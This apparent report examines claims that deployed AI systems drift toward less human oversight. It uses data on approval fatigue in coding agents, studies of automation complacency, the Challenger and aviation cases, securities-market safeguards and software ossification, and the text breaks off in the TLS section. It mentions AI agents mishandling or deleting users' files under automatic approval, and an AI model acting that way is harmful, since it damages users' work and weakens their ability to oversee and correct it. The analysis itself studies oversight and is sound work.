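# Arguments that deployed AI systems inevitably drift toward less oversight

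## What the claim says and what would count against it

Some researchers and policy writers argue that AI systems drift toward less human oversight once they are in use. On this view, commercial and operational pressure makes a system harder to inspect, freer to act without permission and harder to give up. Coding agents offer a small example. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. Under cautious settings, it asks its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. In a test, 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

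Nobody in that example decided that checking should stop. Drift is this kind of gradual change, in which nobody chose any of the small steps as a change of policy. Writers describe similar drift in chatbots and in recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees in a video feed or an online shop. They disagree about the cause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) emphasizes the overseer, whose skill and attention decline as the system is used, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) emphasizes competition between firms. Writers also disagree, less openly, about whether anything could stop the process.

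### Oversight, opacity, autonomy and coupling

Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models it as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, weigh the risks against their goals, decide whether to intervene, and check what the intervention did. A radiologist who overrides a wrong reading from a diagnostic program has completed the loop once. If the radiologist also reports that the program keeps making the same mistake, others can fix the program.

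Usage of "oversight" varies. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation and use "oversight" mostly for governance and for review after the fact. The broad sense of "oversight" covers both, because someone who notices a fault but cannot act on it is not overseeing the system. Still, Manheim and Homewood are surely right that a failure has to be detected before anyone can correct it.

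Opacity is how hard it is to find out what a system did and why. For many current models, the best clue is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. One way to measure opacity is to plant known misbehaviour and count how often an inspector with ordinary access finds it. If the same effort finds less of it each year, opacity has risen. Few people keep such counts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties that oversight depends on.

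Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each step. Measures of it include the share of actions that no person approved and the time a system works between human inputs. How much autonomy appears to have risen can depend heavily on the statistic used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat.

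Coupling is how hard it has become for users or organisations to change a system, switch it off or leave it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the extreme case, in which livelihoods depend on automated processes that people can no longer easily unwind. The most direct way to measure coupling is to remove the system for a day and record how long the work takes to resume and what that costs. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes a similar test of whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. Heavy use is a poor measure of coupling, since someone may rely on a tool every day and still be able to replace it in an hour.

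Opacity, autonomy and coupling can change independently, and an increase in any one of them does not by itself reduce oversight. For example, an agent that only adds up figures may run unattended for weeks while its owner can read its full log and switch it off at any time. A claim that oversight has declined needs evidence that people see less of what the system does, judge it less well, or can no longer stop or correct what they object to.

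### A tendency or a certainty

The tendency claim is that pressures push toward less oversight unless something opposes them, while the inevitability claim is that they eventually reduce oversight regardless of opposition. Both claims predict that oversight will decline where nobody resists, so a long record of unopposed decline doesn't favor either one. Distinguishing them requires cases where someone did resist, for example with a law or a better inspection tool.

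Much of the serious writing makes only the weaker claim, that oversight tends to decline. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It concludes that current oversight rests on foundations "likely to erode, absent effective intervention". The last three words make this a tendency claim, and the report recommends interventions.

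Philosophers of science have long debated statements of this form, which they call *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws. The nineteenth-century economist John Elliot Cairnes wrote that the doctrines of political economy assert "not what will take place, but what would or what tends to take place". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma. If "all A are B" is read strictly, one counterexample makes it false, but adding "if nothing interferes" risks reducing it to the claim that all A are B except when they are not.

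Someone who claims that deployed systems tend toward less oversight has to name the pressure behind the tendency, and say what would count as interference, before looking at the results. Otherwise they can explain away every system that stays under close oversight as an exception, and no observation could count against the claim. The usual remedy is to compare two groups of users who differ only in how much pressure they face, ideally because a researcher assigned them at random, and see whether oversight is worse in the group under more pressure. To test whether frequent approval requests cause fatigue, a researcher could show half the users ten requests an hour and the other half a hundred, and plant the same dangerous command in both sets. If the second group caught it just as often, the claim about fatigue would fail, at least for users like those. Comparing early and late requests within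 a session is weaker evidence, because the people who reach the fiftieth request may differ from those who stop at the tenth.

The inevitability claim is universal, so one lasting reversal would refute it. In such a reversal, oversight of a system declines, then rises and stays up while the system remains in use and the pressure on it continues. A case where the company withdraws the product doesn't count, because the pressure ends too. A lasting reversal would not refute the tendency claim, because a tendency can be overcome in particular cases.

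If oversight of a system increases, a defender of inevitability can reply in two ways, and both change the claim. The first is to say that the increase will not last. No evidence can refute that reply unless it includes a deadline. The second is to say that the drift happens in most systems, or in the industry as a whole, rather than in every system. That is a sensible view, but it is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires a representative count of systems rather than a collection of striking cases.

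The inevitability claim is harder to support than to refute, because no number of past declines in oversight proves that the next attempt at resistance will fail. Its defenders need a mechanism that defeats every counterforce. They usually point to competition, in which a firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that does not. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that two prominent accounts of gradual loss of human influence include only feedback that reinforces the decline. They leave out organised opposition, conflict and changes in how people interpret what is happening to them. The objection identifies a gap in the argument but does not show that opposition would succeed.

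In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners described close human involvement as the current default, and many expected to relax it as confidence grew. One worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires a human to take responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. These findings fit well with the claim that oversight tends to decline, since they show pressure to relax it in some settings and a legal barrier in another. They do not refute the claim that the decline is inevitable, because the study reports no case in which oversight declined and then recovered, and a legislature can repeal a law.

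The distinction also matters in practice. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal took up the idea and argued that attempts to pause or curb development were unfeasible. These claims were about AI development rather than loss of oversight, but calling loss of oversight inevitable could easily have a similar effect. People who think resistance is futile resist less, which makes the prediction seem more accurate than it was.

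### Why fewer approvals need not mean less oversight

Approvals are easy to count, but counting them measures only one form of oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. In one arrangement, the system cannot act until a person approves each action. In the other, it acts by default while a person watches and can halt or redirect it. Many writers call both arrangements "human in the loop", but Baum and Laux use the phrase only for the first.

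A review afterwards comes too late to affect an action unless someone can undo it, but it can change how the system behaves next time. With an automated check, a second program takes the approver's place, blocking some actions and allowing others. People still take part in the oversight if they set the limits in advance, look at what the check blocked and missed, and revise it. If nobody does this, no human oversight remains, however good the program is.

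A gate does not guarantee oversight either. Baum and Laux say that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is not an overseer. Researchers call the decline in attention that leads to this behavior "approval fatigue." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or the need to keep a project moving, so it is weak evidence that users trust the agent.

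Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists: multiply coverage, detection and remediation. Coverage is the share of failures that pass in front of a check, detection the share of those that the check catches, and remediation the share of those that someone stops or repairs in time. In Anthropic's test every planted command produced a request, so coverage was complete, and a refused command does not run, so remediation was too. The testers caught 13.6% overall, which makes the product 0.136. Now suppose, with invented figures, that a developer stops approving anything and watches the agent's work instead, seeing 60% of the failures, recognising half of those and stopping 90% of what they recognise. The product is 0.27. Approvals have fallen to zero and oversight has roughly doubled. With less attentive watching it could just as easily have halved. (The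 formula also treats a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as equal, which limits what one should build on it.)

In the automated version of the same test, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that this is better than constant clicking but pointed out that 11% still got through.

Evidence from ordinary use is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions toward active monitoring, which may be right. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical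 context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions show that users were paying attention, but not how many harmful actions they would have caught.

Developers may also have moved their checking to the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes between inspecting the code an agent writes and inspecting the actions it takes while writing it, and notes that little is known about whether developers who are careful with one are careful with the other.

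### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Collections of failures are the easiest evidence to find and to misread. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them, about 28%, the user had switched on automatic approval. Those 80 reports show a way that things go wrong, but they don't give a rate, which would require knowing how common automatic approval is when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. If the users behind the 290 reports ordinarily used automatic approval at the same rate, it would be hardly more common in the failures than in their ordinary use. Their rate may well differ, since the two sources cover different products and users, and the sessions that end in a report are probably not typical. An absence of reported failures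 isn't proof of good oversight either, since it may only mean that nobody could see them.

A second mistake is to treat one company's figures as general. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own product, which outsiders cannot, so its data are unusually rich. But they describe its own customers, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the agent activity on its public API. Programmers can often undo a bad edit, unlike a hospital that has given a patient the wrong dose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the automated check that did so well in its test. Outside evidence does agree with Anthropic's data on the narrower point about inattention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only 3 read the requests carefully. But a sample of 16 people recruited through departmental mailing lists and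 LinkedIn is too small and selective to show how common the habit is.

The last mistake is to treat a rise in capability as a loss of control. *The oversight paradox* supports its case partly with benchmark scores, including a test of doctoral-level science questions on which the best models went from 39% in 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. Such scores suggest that the overseer's job is getting harder, but they don't measure whether anyone has lost the ability to halt a system or reverse what it did. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. For example, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, so a reported rise in autonomy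 may only be a rise in capability.

Even when a design decision is open to a developer in principle, competitors and customers may make it hard to make, and the claim that systems tend toward less oversight is about that pressure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) complicates the claim by offering a framework in which people might keep control of the things they care about even without direct control over AI systems. Checking whether they have done so requires evidence about outcomes, which benchmark scores and counts of approvals don't provide.

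## Automation in plants, cockpits and markets, 1983 to 2016

Most of the mechanisms that writers now apply to AI come from older research on chemical plants, ferries, aircraft and spacecraft. Psychologists and safety researchers studied why automatic systems still had accidents and why the people in charge often failed to prevent them. The same decades produced some of the best evidence that oversight can grow, because regulators of aviation and share trading learned to monitor more of what automated systems did, even as those systems took on more work.

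### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge looked mainly at the control rooms of process plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement removes what the operator needs to take over.

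Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make the output swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice, and will usually have to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also lose their sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that sense, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

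Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that the plant's owners installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

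Most of the gap in oversight opens on the day the automation is switched on. A slower change resembles drift: the first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills that their successors never acquire, so oversight declines even though the rules and equipment stay the same.

Bainbridge did not think the problem was hopeless. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant could do it automatically. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even when that is less efficient. These remedies cost money or output, and the most reliable plants may need the most training, which is exactly where a manager has the least visible reason to pay for it. That makes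 the argument a tendency claim, with the cost of the remedies as the pressure. (*AI and the ironies of automation* is one of many pieces that apply the argument to AI agents.)

Later experiments tested the claim about attention. Researchers call it "complacency" when people check an automatic system less than its failures warrant, and "automation bias" when people follow a decision aid instead of looking for evidence themselves. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simple simulator by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only job, they caught the failures well. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with a mostly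 reliable aid responded to 59% of the events that the aid did not flag, while students with no aid responded to 97% of the same events.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency mainly where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If they are right, telling overseers to be more careful is a weak remedy, and giving them fewer competing tasks is a better one. The experiments lasted hours, though, so they show that people check reliable machines less, but not that checking keeps falling for years.

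The evidence for Bainbridge's claim about skill is more mixed. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, and they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

### How work moves toward the edge of safety

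Bainbridge explained why a person fails at the moment of takeover. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) tried to explain why organisations get into such moments. He had concluded from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl that pressure to cut costs had moved the whole organisation's behaviour toward an accident, rather than that independent errors had happened to coincide.

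The model treats work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, intolerable workload and unsafe work. Instructions never settle every detail, so people try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move work toward the safety boundary, and people will "very likely" reach it if they can't see it.

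Backup protections can make it harder to see how close a system is to an accident. If a plant has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect, so whether a shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences. Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Separate decisions about harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew routines had each saved time or money, but nobody saw all of them together.

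Rasmussen's model of drift, the best known, also includes a force that opposes it. Safety campaigns can counter drift, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up. Wider safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to stop drift was to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise near it.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the most closely documented case of such movement. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to reach the rings. When it did on earlier flights, they raised the amount of damage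 they considered acceptable.

NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's booster seals in steps. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall centre accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint flexed under pressure, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a senior NASA official waived the rule requiring a backup. After further damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage still sealed. NASA accepted the possibility of damage on that margin of 0.005 inches and continued to fly.

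The Commission's record shows damage to the O-rings, or signs of heat on them, on 2 of the first 9 flights and 12 of the next 15. A safety check probably caused part of the increase. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to test the joints for leaks, and engineers concluded that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal because nothing terrible follows from it. Some flights after a damaged one came back with less damage or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so common that it looked routine. Vaughan adds that the process was kept going by a culture of putting the schedule first and by "structural secrecy", in which senior reviewers depended for information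 on the project teams whose judgement they were meant to check.

The Commission placed more weight on individual managers and on its finding that the final decision-makers did not know Thiokol had initially advised against launching below 53°F. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger launched. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference between Marshall and Thiokol the evening before. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies, because replacing a manager does nothing about structural secrecy.

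Challenger also complicates the idea that nobody chooses drift. Officials chose to sign the reclassification and the waiver, though nobody chose where those decisions would lead. NASA also did not always give in to the pressure to launch. It came to accept damage whose danger was ambiguous, but Vaughan notes that it always stopped flights to repair faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct.

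Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* extended these ideas under the name "drift into failure", which Dekker considers a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, where most systems are otherwise very safe. Dekker's best-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after a worn screw mechanism in the tail failed. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval in steps to about 2,550 hours, and the regulator had accepted this. Each extension looked reasonable because the previous one had caused no accident.

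### Do these theories predict anything?

Researchers chose all of these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how common drift is. An investigator who starts from a crash can nearly always find a series of small concessions that led to it. Dekker warns about this hindsight bias in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) goes further and objects that people explain accidents as drift after the fact, by comparing what happened with an idealised set of rules.

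Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" faces a similar objection. Perrow argued that technologies are prone to failure when their parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record can rule out a future accident. The drift argument has the same weakness if it allows that any company with a good record might be drifting unnoticed.

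Some versions of the argument can be tested, however, and one of Bainbridge's claims partly failed in a simulator. Rasmussen's model predicts that organisations under more financial pressure will be less safe, other things being equal. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose found something close to this in data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits went with higher accident rates, especially among smaller carriers. This is a correlation, and badly run airlines may be both unprofitable and unsafe, but the study did not begin by selecting crashes. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not how many real organisations satisfy them.

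Vaughan's theory, published in a 1996 analysis of the Challenger accident, also seems to fit a later accident, which is a harder test. The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, after years in which NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank. The recurrence is striking, and the official investigators found the same pattern of causes. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, though, because Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff and the investigators used the Challenger analysis as their template.

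Taken together, this is decent evidence that the pressure exists and affects behaviour. None of the theories can predict which organisation will fail or when. They are also little help in estimating how often the opposing forces outweigh the pressure, which requires looking at industries as a whole.

### Aviation: more automation and more records

Airliners became far more automated after the 1970s, and airlines came under more financial pressure, particularly in the United States, where Congress removed most controls on fares and routes in 1978. If those pressures always weakened oversight, oversight in aviation should have weakened over this period.

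Flight recorders gave investigators a much better view of what happened on board. US rules required them from 1958 on large aircraft that flew at high altitude, and the early devices scratched a handful of measurements, such as altitude and airspeed, onto metal foil. Cockpit voice recorders followed in the 1960s. A 1997 rule required airliners built from August 2002 to record 88 kinds of data, including many of the settings of the automatic systems. Digital aircraft were easier to record than mechanical ones, so in this case automation helped reduce opacity.

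Regulators also began to collect reports of mistakes that had not caused accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports as a neutral party. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. By 2016 the scheme had received more than a million reports. It addresses a central problem in Rasmussen's model, which is that breaking a single defence has no visible effect.

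Accident rates fell over the same period. The FAA credits a joint programme of government and industry with cutting the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline up to the end of 2016. Better engines and navigation contributed, as did the automation itself, and a falling accident rate does not measure oversight. But the decline is hard to reconcile with the view that cost pressure steadily pushes a whole industry past the limits of safe operation.

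Bainbridge's problem persisted. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later with 228 people aboard. French investigators reported that the crew never recognised the stall, and that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They recommended such training. In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more practice at hand-flying, and later that year it required training in recovery from full stalls.

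In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that pilots typically used automation for about 90% of flight time and that the FAA had no adequate way to check whether they kept up their manual skills. Oversight by investigators and regulators had grown by then, but pilots' ability to take over from the automation was in some doubt.

The aviation safety system also needed continued attention to keep working. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Flight recorder data helped reveal the fault within weeks of the first crash, but this did not prevent the second. US regulators then grounded the aircraft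 for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

### Securities markets: checks that came back

Automated trading is a cleaner example of oversight that declined and then recovered. A firm that isn't a member of a US exchange has to trade there through a broker. By the late 2000s, some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the brokers' names, without the brokers checking them first. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that this "unfiltered access" made up 38% of US share trading. Checks took time and customers were competing over fractions of a second, so competition removed a safeguard, much as drift theories would predict.

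The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, proposed to end the practice in January 2010. Its market access rule required brokers to run automatic checks on each order before it reached an exchange, for example to block orders that exceeded a credit limit or looked like mistakes. Brokers had to keep direct control of the checks, even for customers' orders.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 happened before the SEC had adopted the rule. That afternoon, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor had set the program to follow trading volume and ignore price and time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, partly managed by hand, had taken more than five hours. Share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least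 60% away from where they had been moments earlier. The futures market stabilised after an automatic five-second pause.

Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, took almost five months to publish a full reconstruction of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, partly because no single record of orders across the exchanges existed. The reconstruction missed conduct that came to light in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using fake orders to manipulate the futures market on that day and others. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year.

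Accounts of this period often present the main safeguards as responses to both the flash crash and the failure of Knight Capital in 2012. The order of events was less tidy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | SEC proposes the market access rule |
| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash |
| May 2010 | SEC proposes a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders and trades |
| June 2010 | Exchanges begin to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves |
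| November 2010 | SEC adopts the market access rule, which starts to apply in July 2011 |
| May to July 2012 | SEC approves price limits for individual shares and adopts the audit trail rule |
| 1 August 2012 | Knight Capital loses more than $460 million |
| April 2013 | The price limits begin to take effect |
| November 2014 | SEC adopts rules on the reliability of exchanges' own computer systems |
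| November 2016 | SEC approves the detailed plan for the audit trail |

Knight's failure therefore happened under the new rule, and it shows how little a rule on paper can achieve. A technician copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. When the market opened, that server began sending out orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the opening, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. In an example that fits Bainbridge's argument, staff trying to stop the orders made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

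In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The SEC found, among other failings, that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. By then, investors had rescued Knight and it had merged with a competitor.

The trading halts also had problems. On 24 August 2015 they stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, and some traders found it harder to value the funds while their components were halted. Regulators later adjusted the rules. In March 2020, market-wide halts took effect on four days as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. The audit trail took longest, with brokers not starting to report to it until 2020, a decade after the flash crash. In 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual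 investors' names and addresses.

Even so, the market access rule comes close to being a lasting reversal, which would refute the claim that oversight inevitably declines in every case. Competition reduced oversight, a regulator restored it, and it has remained in place since 2011 while automated trading and competition over speed have continued. People set limits in advance and software applies them to every order, but nobody went back to approving orders by hand.

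### Why correction was possible

Accidents in these industries were hard to hide, because a crashed airliner or a share price that falls to one cent gets attention from people who previously had no interest in the technology. Still, regulators didn't always need a public disaster. The SEC proposed the market access rule before the flash crash, and the confidential reports let aviation authorities learn from errors that had harmed nobody. It mattered more that somebody outside the company could find out what had happened.

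Investigators could also compel answers. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony, and since 1975 it has been independent of the department that contains the FAA. The Board cannot make rules, but the department must reply to its recommendations. The SEC can investigate, write rules and fine firms that break them. NASA, by contrast, had no permanent independent investigator. The Challenger accident was highly visible and the Presidential Commission that investigated it had ample powers, but the Commission disbanded after finishing its work. According to Vaughan, NASA then created a new safety office without the direct authority that the Commission had recommended, and local safety staff still depended on the activities they checked for their funding. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers again. A permanent investigator might not have saved Columbia, but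 nobody with independent authority was there to object as the reforms weakened.

Finally, the costs of failure fell on several parties that could help prevent it. After a crash, airlines, manufacturers and their insurers can all face claims. The market access rule made brokers responsible for their customers' orders, which gave them a reason to refuse the fastest and least supervised connection even when a customer wanted it. Because every broker had to comply, none lost business by being careful. Aviation balanced liability with protection for pilots who reported honest mistakes, since people who expect punishment for every error have good reason not to report those that did no damage.

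## Software and protocols that became hard to change, 1990s to 2026

Brokers had about eight months to change their systems when the SEC required them to check every order. Some software takes far longer to correct because other people have built on it in ways its makers never see. Engineers say that software, or a protocol (a set of rules for the messages computers exchange), has ossified when so much depends on its present behaviour that they can hardly change it. This report treats ossification as an extreme form of coupling.

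### Why software resists correction

The computer scientist Manny Lehman studied the growth of a large IBM operating system around 1970 and later proposed several "laws of software evolution". The first is that a program in real-world use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. The second is that this adaptation makes the program more complex "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Rickard, in *Laws of Software Evolution*, equates the added complexity with technical debt, the future work that today's shortcuts create. Both laws describe tendencies, since work can hold the problem off. Later studies disagree about how well Lehman's laws describe real projects.

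Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the developers promise in the documentation. Feathers adds in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force developers to preserve behaviour they would rather drop. The law is a rule of thumb from people who maintain large systems, and "all" is surely an exaggeration, but it explains why even an obvious bug can become permanent.

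Microsoft Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft copied the error from Lotus 1-2-3, a leading spreadsheet program of the 1980s, so that Excel could exchange files with it. Excel stores a date as a count of days, starting with 1 for 1 January 1900. It assigns 60 to 29 February 1900, which did not exist, so every later date has a number that is one too high. For example, 1 January 2026 is stored as 46,023 when the true count is 46,022. Later dates still display correctly because Excel uses the same count to read the numbers back. If Microsoft corrected the count, Excel would display the old 46,023 as 2 January, and deadlines in existing workbooks would move by a day. Customers could convert their files, but they would also have to find every other program that reads or writes those numbers. The benefit would be correct weekdays for the first two months of 1900. Microsoft has kept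 the error and explains why in its support pages.

### How network equipment held up TLS 1.3

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts connections between browsers and websites. Its designers planned for new versions. A browser opened a connection by naming the newest version it supported, and the server was meant to reply with the newest version they both supported. Some servers instead disconnected when they met a version they didn't know. Boeck's *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance* dates the problem to 2003 or earlier. The mistake had no effect until a newer version came out, so the programmers who made it got no warning.

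Browser makers were reluctant to let those connections fail because, as Ristic (2016) notes, users blame the browser when a site stops working. Most browsers retried with older protocol versions. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (Sullivan) explains that an attacker on the network could fake a failure and push the browser back to SSL 3.0, a 1990s predecessor of TLS. In October 2014, researchers published POODLE, an attack that could reveal data encrypted with SSL 3.0. Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most of the faulty servers had been fixed.

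The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that the remaining servers could handle a new version number, but scans showed that over 3% could not. David Benjamin, a Google engineer, proposed that browsers should claim to use TLS 1.2 and list the versions they supported in a separate field that older servers would ignore. This worked for servers but not for middleboxes, the firewalls and other devices that inspect traffic passing through a network.

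In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for some of their users. Chrome's connections to Gmail succeeded 98.3% of the time with TLS 1.2 but only 92.3% with the draft. The draft failed more often partly because it left out fields that had been in the protocol since SSL 3.0. These fields no longer did anything useful, but some middleboxes required them.

The designers restored the fields so that a TLS 1.3 connection looked like TLS 1.2 resuming an earlier session. Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, reports a good test of this change. About 160,000 copies of Firefox tried each version five times in shuffled order, and a version counted as failing only if all five attempts failed.

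| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | 1.58% |
| TLS 1.3 draft | 2.91% |
| TLS 1.3 draft, disguised as TLS 1.2 | 1.63% |

The same copies of Firefox tried all three versions, so differences between users can't explain the gap. The sample included only users of a US English test release, so the size of the gap may differ among other users. At 1.3 percentage points, an update would break connections for about 1.3 million of every 100 million users.

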